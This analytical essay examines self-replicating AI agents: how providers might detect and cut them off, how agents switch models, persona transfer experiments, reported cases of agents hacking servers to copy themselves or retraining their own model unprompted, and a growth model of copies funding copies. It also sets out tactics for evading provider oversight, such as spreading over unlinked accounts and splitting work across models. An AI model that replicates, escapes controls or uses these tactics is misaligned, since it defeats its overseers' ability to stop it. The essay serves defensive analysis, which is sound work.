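The second route can reach the most copies of an agent on a closed model, because copies on many hosts may all depend on one provider. A distributed network such as the one Moltbunker promised would protect the copies only from the hosting companies. The post's worst case combines such a network with an open model.

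The host knows who rents the server and can see that the server makes frequent calls to a model, but the host can't normally read those calls because the connection is encrypted. The provider can read the prompts and knows which network address they came from. By sharing this information, they could identify the server and the person who pays for it. The post recommends that hosts look for servers that frequently call model providers, and that providers work out how to recognise calls from self-replicating agents.

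Cutting off an agent's money takes longer to work if the agent has already bought credit, which it can keep using unless the provider also freezes the balance. The post expresses uncertainty about how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token and includes a request for advice from readers.

The fourth route is the hardest to use responsibly. A flaw that disabled BobClaw's copies would probably exist in every installation of the same version of OpenClaw, including those run by people who had done nothing wrong. Exploiting the flaw could also mean breaking into those people's machines.

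None of these routes is certain to have a permanent effect. The post gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program. In 2021, authorities from eight countries worked together to seize servers and make arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

### When a copy looks like any other customer

All of this assumes that the provider can tell which agents to stop. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that it may become very hard to distinguish acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. The shop's mail agent and a copy that nobody controls might send almost identical prompts. Google had a similar difficulty with people who gave Gemini false but plausible reasons for asking about security flaws. Google points out that some of those questions would have been harmless if the reasons had been true.

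If uncontrolled copies were rare, even an accurate filter would mostly flag legitimate customers. Suppose a million accounts run agents and 100 of them belong to uncontrolled copies. A filter that catches 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 99 copies and about 10,000 legitimate customers. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 legitimate customers for each copy.

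Providers can best detect copies by looking for groups of accounts that send similar prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is unremarkable from one customer, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability, and that pattern was evidence of distillation. Copies of an agent should be at least as easy to group, because they start with the same persona, instructions and memories. Anthropic already has tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

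Some honest businesses would match the same pattern. A company that sells mail agents to 500 shops might give every agent the same instructions, and each shop might have its own account. But the company can explain this and prove who it is, so the provider doesn't have to decide from the prompts alone whether the agents are harmful. It can ask the account holders why they all run the same agent, and suspend those who can't prove their identity. Asking by email wouldn't be enough, because an agent could write a convincing reply, but an identity check would be much harder for it to pass.

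This approach does little against a single copy or a few on unrelated accounts, and it becomes less effective as the copies' files become less similar. It also can't detect a group until one has formed. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that the best chance of stopping such agents is before they have spread far, but that is when a provider would have the fewest similar accounts to compare.

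## Moving to another model when access is lost

A copy that a provider has cut off can go back to work if it can reach a different model. The switch replaces the model and keeps the scaffold, instructions and memory.

Switching models can require only a very small change. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, documents a tool that lets an agent switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one mid-task, starting with the next call. The agent can choose only among models that its owner has listed, and the owner presumably needs an account with each provider. The agent must also use the tool while it still has access to its old model. Once that access is lost, only a fallback written into the scaffold can make the switch.

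### Where the agent can go

| New model | What the agent needs | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version from the same provider | The account it already has | The same provider |
| Another provider's closed model | An account or key there | The new provider |
| An open-weight model that a company hosts | An account or key with that company | That company, though others may host the same model |
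| An open-weight model on rented processors | A much larger server and the weight file | The firm that rents out the server |
| An open-weight model on local hardware | A machine with enough memory | Whoever controls the machine or its connection |

When a provider retires an old model, the easiest replacement is the provider's newer version, but an agent whose account the provider has closed can't use it. That agent could switch to another company's closed model, but it would still depend on a provider that has its own checks and prices and can refuse to serve it.

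Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security analyst who says that attackers can now run GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines instead of buying stolen API keys. The difficulty is getting hardware that can run such a model. In the tests that Palisade published in May 2026, even the smallest open-weight model ran on a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest ran on two, while BobClaw's $5 server has no comparable hardware.

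### The same files with a different reader

If the shop's mail agent moves to another company's model, SOUL.md still contains the instruction to be patient with angry customers, but one model may follow it by writing two kind sentences and another by writing five paragraphs of apology. The rule against large refunds without approval also remains, but a model that follows instructions loosely might break it.

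A subtler problem is that the new model may misread the old model's notes. For example, the old model might write "refunds: check first" in MEMORY.md just after dealing with a refund to an old bank card. After a restart, the old model would also have only those three words, but it would read them with the same habits it had when it wrote them. The new model might check the amount instead of the card.

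Some evidence suggests that an agent's notes lose little value when a weaker model writes them. *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution*, a paper on agents that rewrite their own memory, prompts and tools, found that edits by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, helped about as much as edits by a far stronger model. It treats using the edits as a separate ability, which varies with model strength in a very different way. An agent could therefore spend a month on a weak fallback model and still leave good notes for its return to a better one. It is harder to predict how much the fallback model would benefit from the notes it inherited.

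### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In 2025 some people formed intense relationships with characters that appeared in their conversations with GPT-4o. These "awakened" personas all ran on this one OpenAI model and talked a lot about their own existence. Some spread by persuading users to share prompts that would bring out the same character for someone else.

The researchers who ran the April 2026 persona experiment describe how OpenAI ended this. It first trained its models not to support such personas, then redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched off GPT-4o in its chat interface, despite protests. The prompts are still available. Some users tried to move their AI companions to other models, but pasting an old conversation into a new model generally didn't reproduce the character faithfully.

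That is a real case of a provider removing a model that a replicating pattern of text depended on, and the removal largely worked. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's complete control of the weights and hardware, its willingness to train against the personas, and the lack of another developer offering the personas somewhere to move. They may overstate how much OpenAI was targeting the personas, because companies also retire old models for commercial reasons.

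The case applies only partly to BobClaw. A change of voice takes away most of what a companion's user wanted, but a shop owner may not mind it as long as the parcels arrive.

### A persona that planned its own transfer

The researchers then tested whether a persona could do better with more help. They took an awakened persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations, adjusting the model's weights so that it strongly supported the persona. This fine-tuned model was the "original" in the experiment.

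The original then planned its own move with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude explained what fine-tuning could do, asked the original what a successor should preserve, and turned the answers into a specification of topics, behaviour and vocabulary. Claude then played the user in 50 new conversations while the original answered in character. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o on only those 50 conversations to produce the "offspring", and later did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

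In one test, each model rated seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to +2, without the persona's prompt. Its score was its rating of the awakened description minus its average rating of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original +0.88 and the offspring +1.38, so on this test the 50 conversations that the persona had specified worked at least as well as the researchers' own 224. Llama's score rose only slightly, from +0.25 to +0.42. Each score is based on only four trials.

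A second test measured how well the original could recognise itself. The original wrote 50 questions, the researchers put each one to two models, and the original judged which of the two answers was its own. A score near 50% means it couldn't tell the answers apart.

| The original's answers compared with those of | How often it picked its own |
|---|---|
| The original again, as a control | 52% |
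| The offspring, with the persona's prompt | 58% |
| The fine-tuned Llama, with the prompt | 52% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |
| The offspring, without the prompt | 98% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, without the prompt | 100% |

The researchers count the scores of 58% and 52% as successful replication. But with 50 questions, a score of 58% is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 71%, so the offspring may have been recognisable some of the time. Under an earlier version of the judging instructions, the original model chose the fine-tuned Llama over itself in 74% of cases. The researchers thought exaggerated imitations were fooling it, which is plausible, but they then rewrote the instructions, and the final figures depend on that revision.

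The 22% is the oddest result, because it means that the original identified ordinary GPT-4o, given the persona's prompt but no fine-tuning, as itself in 39 of 50 cases. It evidently detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Together with the 98%, this suggests that the answers sounded right mainly because of the prompt. An OpenClaw agent's character is already in a text file, so on a closely related model it might need no fine-tuning to sound like itself.

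This test measured only whether the offspring sounded right. It did not require the offspring to run a mailbox for a week, use tools, recover from an error or keep its own accounts in order, so it did not test its competence at long tasks. The researchers also supplied the accounts, the money and the training pipeline, so the persona directed its transfer without having to carry it out. The fine-tuned GPT-4o stayed on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could delete it, and only the Llama version used weights beyond OpenAI's control.

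### Ability and refusals

Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* has the best figures on competence because its researchers gave six closed models the same task and scaffold. Each agent had to break into a test server and set up a working open-weight model there. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests.

| Model | Released | Runs it refused | Success in the remaining runs |
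|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |

An agent that moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have become five times as likely to succeed, with no change to its files. One that lost access to Opus 4.6 and switched to GPT-5.4 would have had more than half its runs refused. If refusals count as failures, its success rate would have dropped from 73% to 15%.

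Open-weight models didn't consistently refuse less often than closed ones. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, while Qwen3.6-35B refused in none of 31. The comparison with closed models is rough because the researchers tested the open-weight models with other scaffolds and more versions of the prompt. Most agents do work that no model would refuse, so refusals matter here mainly because an agent's new model may refuse to help it copy itself.

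The test servers were deliberately weak. Each had one easily exploited flaw and no added defences, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but are poor evidence of how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

### When Claude installs Qwen

For the closed models, the researchers placed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a scaffold and configuration files on the starting machine, and the Claude or GPT agent installed them on the target. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, each time producing a working agent that ran on Qwen rather than Claude.

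Palisade's figures roughly show how far such an agent falls short of the Fudan condition of equal function. Qwen3.5-122B completed the same task in 19% of its own runs, excluding refusals. If Claude installs Qwen with a probability of 0.81 and Qwen then repeats the task with a probability of 0.19, the chance of replicating falls by more than three quarters in one generation, and both steps succeed about 15% of the time.

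An agent's purpose could survive a move to another model. A reader of the forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a closed model unable to take its own weights might instead put its message into the instructions of an open-weight agent and let that agent spread it. This is speculation, and Palisade didn't test it, but BobClaw would be doing the same thing if it gave its SOUL.md to Qwen. The new agent would have BobClaw's instructions and memories but would apply them with Qwen's judgement, so "descendant" seems a better word for it than "copy".

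The open-weight models could copy their own weights to other machines. In Palisade's longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied its weights, scaffold and prompt there, and started the new instance. That instance did the same to a server in Finland, and the instance in Finland did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

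Copying a scaffold to a new server takes perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, so the API-based agent replicates several times faster. But revoking a key would not have affected the four Qwen instances, because each had its own model. To stop them, someone would have had to deal with four machines from three companies on three continents.

The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. The researchers had arranged the network so that each instance would find its next target under the same name. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, success rates were 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the hops are independent and the agent can't retry, it completes all three about once in a thousand attempts. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that Palisade's result was "more a worm with a planner attached". This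 describes the behaviour fairly, although older worms had no planner.

In a minority of runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without any suggestion that it should. An API-based agent can therefore switch to an open-weight successor without storing a huge weights file in advance, as long as it has a suitable machine and the weights are publicly available to download.

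### Agents that alter the model they run on

An agent with access to its model's weights can also change that model instead of moving to another. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports a case from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. During a test, an agent retrained the Qwen model it was running on and replaced the old version with the new one. Nobody had told it to change its own model. The replacement may have been a side effect of the agent's task rather than an attempt at self-preservation.

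According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities deliberately tried something similar. Their November 2026 preprint describes giving an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters direct access to its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edits in five of the eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers one family of models and one kind of problem.

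An agent on a closed model cannot change its own weights because it has no access to them, but it might be able to improve its replacement. The Rio Times describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An agent that expected to lose its account could in principle use its last weeks of access to prepare the open-weight model it would fall back on. However, doing better on school-style maths problems is far from being able to run a business's mail, let alone look after a population of copies.

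### Cheap devices as a last resort

Renting a large processor means dealing with another company that can close an account. In an October 2026 study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman looked at insecure household devices, which nobody rents out.

To find out whether such devices could run a useful model, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B across them, with two layers on each box. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that rate a 500-token reply takes 21 minutes, not counting the time to read the prompt. The hourly output of the 15 boxes would be about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 200,000 for the busy copy in the earlier cost examples. A smaller model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of device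 that the researchers tried, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

In the spreading test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the test, so the stronger models that The Straits Times mentions were presumably closed. GLM-5.2 left a much smaller model on each device, so its success raises the same question as Claude's with Qwen.

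Anthropic's researchers had left the devices' debugging connection without a password, and they call the results an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. No model small enough to run on the devices can complete the sequence yet. Anthropic expected small models to be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Outside opinion has been more skeptical. Ciaran Martin's complaint about vendor exaggeration was aimed at this study. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening with one very small model is weak evidence, but it illustrates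 how far ordinary home hardware is from the hardware that runs Claude.

Even a large number of devices would supply little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports the study's estimate that Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, had about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 processors. That would be enough to run 20 of the two-processor Qwen agents in Palisade's tests, if dividing the work among the devices wasted no computing power.

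Internet providers would also be able to see the large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate. When providers quarantined customers infected by the Mirai network, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers got no notice. Copying a 50-kilobyte scaffold would not produce large transfers for providers to look for.

An agent that has lost a closed model could therefore persist on household devices but could hardly do its old job there. The researchers don't claim that replication has to take this form. They also mention a model that breaks into data centres quickly, and one that tricks people into giving it computing credit. The second kind of agent could keep using a closed model.

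### How long the provider's control lasts

A provider's refusal to serve an agent is most effective when only closed models can keep it running. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects the first such agents to call leading commercial models. In a reply to a reader, its author adds that as open-weight models improve, these agents will gradually give way to ones that run their own models. How long this takes depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

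Palisade's results give a rough measure, for one task, of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. By 7 May 2026, the date of the paper, Qwen3.6-27B had a success rate of 33%. It had matched GPT-5.4, which was about two months old, and passed Claude Opus 4.5, which was about six months old, but it was still far below Opus 4.6, which was about three months old. On this task, open-weight models were thus very close to OpenAI's models and between about three and six months behind Anthropic's.

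Those figures probably make the open-weight models look better than they are. They come from a few dozen runs against easy targets, and a lead that looks small on an easy task can be much larger on one that takes a week. In June 2026 Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, predicted that an open model would rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, Axios reported. Fable was already out, so even a developer with reason to be optimistic was allowing for a lag that could reach six months or more.

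Suppose an agent needs a certain level of ability to stay running without help, and open-weight models reach that level six months after closed ones. For those six months, the developers of closed models can stop every such agent by refusing to serve it. After that, the agent can switch to an open model, so refusal only makes it less capable. Refusal is still useful, because the best closed models will have improved, and defenders can use them while the agent can't. An agent might also divide its work, sending the hardest steps to a closed model and the rest to an open one, so the closed model's provider would see only part of what it was doing.

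Hardware makes the period longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. An open-weight model good enough to replace Claude is likely to need data-centre processors at first, and the companies that rent those out also have customers' names and payment details and can switch a machine off. But there are many more of these companies than developers of leading closed models, and a firm that rents out a bare server doesn't normally receive the agent's prompts, so it would have to find the agent from its bills and network traffic.

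## Whether copies could pay for themselves and multiply

A copy needs money for as long as it runs, whichever model it uses. Alice's accounts can pay for BobClaw and one or two copies, but a larger population would have to earn its own money. The population could grow only if the average copy earned enough to set up more than one successor before somebody cut it off.

### What agents have earned

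Anthropic's Project Vend put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money and sold tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

In the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as manager, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and the company suspects that the shop improved despite the manager. People still stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and stopped Claudius from agreeing to an illegal contract for onions. Anthropic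 does not report the cost of the model calls, so an agent that had to buy its own tokens might not have made a profit selling the same snacks and T-shirts.

Anthropic's staff were fairly friendly customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

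Andon Labs, the start-up that helped run Project Vend, later opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 after about five months. Model calls alone had cost about the same, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left.

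Sales therefore averaged about $133 a day, and the model cost about the same, before rent, wages or stock. The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the shop's balance. With $20,000 in sales, that fall means the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the model bill come to $57,500, which leaves $2,500 for stock and two people's wages, so Andon Labs presumably pays some of the costs from elsewhere.

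A copied agent wouldn't need premises or shop assistants, but it would still have to pay for the model. Luna's model bill is about 70% of what the busy copy in the earlier examples would spend in a day on Claude Opus 5.5 with caching. Luna's pricing, such as $48 for a book that normally costs $25, can't have helped either.

Agents do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where three models ran competing machines. Because that balance includes any starting money, the agent made at most $31 per simulated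 day. The balance might already account for the cost of the model, since a secondary summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, mentions a charge of $100 per million output tokens. However, Andon Labs also runs the shop, which loses money.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers work closer to what a copy could do from a rented server. It gives agents 240 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $140,000 in total, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the jobs. By 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

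The median job paid $200. If clients paid that price only for acceptable work, Fable 5.2 would earn about $83 per attempt and Opus 5.5 about $43. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers the July 2026 tests, gives a spending cap of $50 per job for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 would lose about $67 per attempt if it spent $150, and Opus 5.5 would lose about $7 if it spent $50.

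These losses are worst cases, because the Center chose caps that most attempts would not reach. The average job also paid nearly $600, much more than the median, and the Center found that a model's success rate was no lower on jobs that took people longer. An agent that picked larger, better-paid jobs might therefore make a profit on Fable 5.2.

The index supplies the jobs, whereas a copy would have to find clients, persuade them to hire it and get paid, probably through a platform with its own identity checks. It would also have to recognise which work was good enough to send. An automated judge that the Center built from a leading model accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. A freelancer who misjudged work in the same way would send out a lot of bad work and soon get bad reviews.

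Outside such tests, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions agents that trade on prediction markets, take gig work, launch cryptocurrency tokens or apply for jobs. According to the post, many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but hype makes the successes hard to verify. One product on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw, which suggests that some of the income comes from selling advice to other owners who hope to profit.

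### Automaton and payments without a person

Automaton is open-source software from the Conway project. According to CryptoRank, its creator, Sigil Wen, claimed on X on 17 February 2026 to have built an AI that supports itself and reproduces without human help. Wen's description of the project includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agent buys its computing from the project's own service, Conway Cloud.

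The promoters' figures measure interest. BestHub's *Automaton* reports more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of launch and 3,500 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A registration shows only that somebody started an agent, not that the agent covered its bill, let alone paid for a descendant. Testing Wen's claim would take figures like those for Luna, showing what an automaton earned, what it spent and who supplied its first money. Wen also reports that he bought more servers for Conway Cloud himself, so the supply of servers depended partly on a human.

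EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen with "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to taking AI out of the human feedback loop and argued that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI. His objection is about who corrects the agents, so it would stand even if every automaton made a profit. Wen could answer that customers correct an agent when they refuse to pay, but that gives no say to people it harms who were never its customers.

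Agents can already make and receive payments in several ways. Luna has a card in its owners' name. Claudius could send customers a payment link but had to ask a person before buying anything. A protocol called x402 removes the need to ask by letting a program pay for something on the web when it requests it. Bankless reports that the internet company Cloudflare supports x402 for agents that buy tools and content. Conway Cloud claims to sell servers and model use for stablecoins (cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a steady value), without an account or identity check. According to Bankless, nobody has verified whether Conway Cloud can do this at any meaningful scale.

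A wallet lets an API-based agent pay for a closed model, but it doesn't get the agent accepted as a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to account holders, so the agent has to buy access through somebody who has an account. If Conway Cloud sells access to a closed model, it is a reseller, and the model's provider could close Conway's accounts and cut off every automaton that uses the model through it.

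### A condition for growth

Suppose a copy earns a surplus of s dollars a day after paying for its tokens and its server. It keeps its access for L days on average, and a new copy costs K dollars to establish. Over its lifetime the copy saves sL dollars, which is enough to found

R = sL/K

new copies on average. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

In a hypothetical case where each copy saves $5 a day (s) and starting a new copy costs $50 (K), a copy must survive K/s, or 10 days, to fund one replacement. A copy that survives 7 days saves $35 and starts 0.7 new copies on average, so 100 copies would shrink to about 3 after ten generations. If copies survive 14 days, each saves $70 and starts 1.4 new copies on average, and 100 copies would grow to about 2,900 over the same number of generations.

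The commands that set up a copy cost a few dollars at most, so K consists mainly of the first deposit, the cost of getting an account, and the cost of failed attempts. A surplus of $5 a day is optimistic but not absurd. If Fable 5.2 spent $50 on each attempt at a $200 job, its expected surplus would be about $33 per attempt, so it would need to attempt such a job every six or seven days to average $5 a day. Luna's surplus is negative, and an agent without a surplus can't pay for copies, however long it survives. A donor could pay instead, but the number of copies would then depend on the donor's money.

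The formula is slightly too generous, because an agent can't found 0.4 of a copy. Suppose a copy saves $50, founds a new one, starts saving again, and loses whatever it has saved when it is cut off. If it is equally likely to lose its access on any day, the average number of copies it founds is

1/(e^(1/R) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. For R = 1.4 this comes to 0.96, so the population that seemed to grow by 40% a generation would slowly shrink. It would need an average lifetime of about 14.4 days to hold steady.

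Copies could avoid that waste by keeping their savings in a shared wallet. Each living copy would then pay for s/K new copies a day, while a fraction 1/L of the population would disappear daily. The population would change by s/K − 1/L a day. For a 14-day lifetime, that is 10% minus 7.1%, or about 2.9%, so the population would double roughly every 24 days. But a provider or a payment company could use the shared wallet to link the copies' accounts.

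### What each control changes

The table starts from the illustrative case in which R is 1.4.

| Control | What it changes | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on new accounts | K rises | At $100 per new copy, R falls to 0.7 |
| Faster detection and revocation | L falls | At 7 days, R falls to 0.7 |
| Higher token prices | s falls, and K rises a little | At a surplus of $2.50 a day, R falls to 0.7 |
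| Spending caps | K rises once an account is full | None until the copies need another account |
| Models that refuse to write the copying commands | K rises, or copying stops | R could fall to 0 |
| Closing linked accounts together | Many copies lose access at once | R may barely change, but extinction becomes more likely |

Doubling K has the same effect as halving L or the surplus s, but the surplus may be the easiest of the three to change by that much. If a copy takes in $15 a day and spends $10, a 25% rise in its costs cuts its surplus from $5 to $2.50.

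The terms would also change as the population grew. A provider can more easily group copies with similar prompts when there are more of them, which shortens L, and the supply of cheap accounts may run out, which raises K. The surplus would fall too, because a shop needs only one agent to handle its mail, and a hundred identical freelancers would underbid one another. In the Vending-Bench competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. A population could therefore start with R above 1 and level off when R reached 1, without dying out or taking over the market.

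### Losses that come together

R is an average, so it can be high even when the risk of extinction is large. Suppose a population of copies depends on one API key. Each fortnight it has a 70% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of losing every copy because the provider revokes the key. On average it multiplies by 1.4 each fortnight, as in the earlier example. After ten fortnights the average population is 29 times its original size, but there is a 97% chance that no copies are left. The average is high only because the population is 1,024 times its original size in the other 3% of cases.

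A population of copies is much more likely to survive if their accounts are unrelated. If each copy creates new copies and loses access independently of the others, at constant rates, a population that starts from one copy eventually dies out with probability 1/R. For R = 1.4 that is 71%, because the first copy may well lose its account before it creates another. If the population starts from ten copies, the probability is 0.71^10, or about 3%.

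In most real cases, the copies would be only partly independent, because separate accounts may share a card and may all depend on the same model. A provider may therefore gain more from finding the links between accounts than from closing individual accounts slightly faster.

### Thirteen thousand replicas in twelve hours

A much higher growth figure comes from Palisade, whose agents broke into test servers and installed open-weight models there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a public simulator that uses the success rates and times from those tests to model copies making further copies. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes.

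The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit, because the test servers had weak defences and the agents knew which machines to attack. A real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors. The figure also appears to be calculated as if every replica were as capable as Opus, although the replicas in the tests ran on Qwen, which was much weaker at this task.

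An API-based copy pays for every call, whereas the owner of a hijacked machine pays for the electricity and processor used by a copy running on it. At $50 each, 13,000 API-based copies would cost $650,000 to establish, not counting those the provider closed along the way. At the illustrative growth rate with a shared wallet, one copy would take about eleven months to become 13,000, if it didn't die out first.

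In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) expects some agents to settle into niches on the internet where they live off existing infrastructure, beyond human control. An API-based copy with a stolen key comes closest to this, because until somebody notices the theft, it can have money to spare even if it earns little.

### How readily agents make copies

The growth condition assumes that an agent with enough money will spend it on a copy. Zhang and colleagues tested how readily agents copy themselves when the instructions don't mention copying. They compared 21 agents built on 18 models, three of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent had ten trials in each of two scenarios.

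In the first scenario, the agent's service was overloaded, and adding instances was a normal way to fix it. In the second, the agent was instructed to keep the service available while an automatic process kept removing its instances. The researchers counted a trial as overuse if the agent created more replicas than the task required.

The paper concludes that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Whether the results support this depends on what counts as "pronounced".

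| Agents that overused replicas in | Overload scenario | Removal scenario | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 trials | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| At least 5 of 10 trials | 7 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The claim holds for agents that often overused replicas in either scenario. Only one agent, a version of Qwen3-32B, did so in both. "Uncontrolled" is also a strong word for the overload scenario, where creating more instances than needed meant overdoing an ordinary repair.

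The evidence for two other claims in the paper is weak. In one variation of the overload scenario, the instructions forbade the agent to consume cluster resources, and the paper describes the Claude models as complying perfectly. In its results, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in all ten trials. In another variation, the agent also faced shutdown if it failed, and the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself rose from 20% to 30%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that survival pressure brings the risk back, but with ten trials the increase amounts to one trial.

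Each of the six agents on closed models overused replicas in at least three of ten removal trials, while only 5 of the 15 open-weight agents overused them at all. The agents on closed models might have been more inclined to copy themselves, or their models might have been more capable. The difference might also be because they copied only their scaffold and settings, while an open-weight agent had to copy its weights as well, which is slower and gives it more chances to fail.

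The researchers supplied the cluster, the permissions and the model access. They describe the cost of API replicas as negligible and leave budget exhaustion to future work. Their results are therefore evidence that agents may make unnecessary copies when copies are free. An agent that paid $50 for each copy might be more careful, or it might run out of money.

### What selection could change

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that once such agents were spreading, those that spread best would become more common, so the population would get better at surviving and more inclined to replicate. The argument requires that copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that these differences affect how many further copies each one makes.

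Copies of an OpenClaw agent would easily meet the first two requirements. Each can edit its own instructions and memory, and a new copy inherits the edited files exactly. Unlike an animal, it also inherits what its parent learned, because the files record it. Copies could also exchange parts of their files, so a useful note might spread between long-separate lineages. According to the post, most edits would leave the agent working. This is plausible because a model can usually make sense of a clumsy or contradictory instruction, whereas a random change to ordinary code often breaks the program.

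Small differences between copies could greatly affect how fast their lines grow. Suppose one copy switches to the one-hour prompt cache, which cuts the cost of its regular wake-ups from $2.16 to 43 cents a day. Its surplus rises from $5 to $6.73, and R rises from 1.4 to 1.88. After ten generations, its line would have about 20 times as many members as an otherwise identical line.

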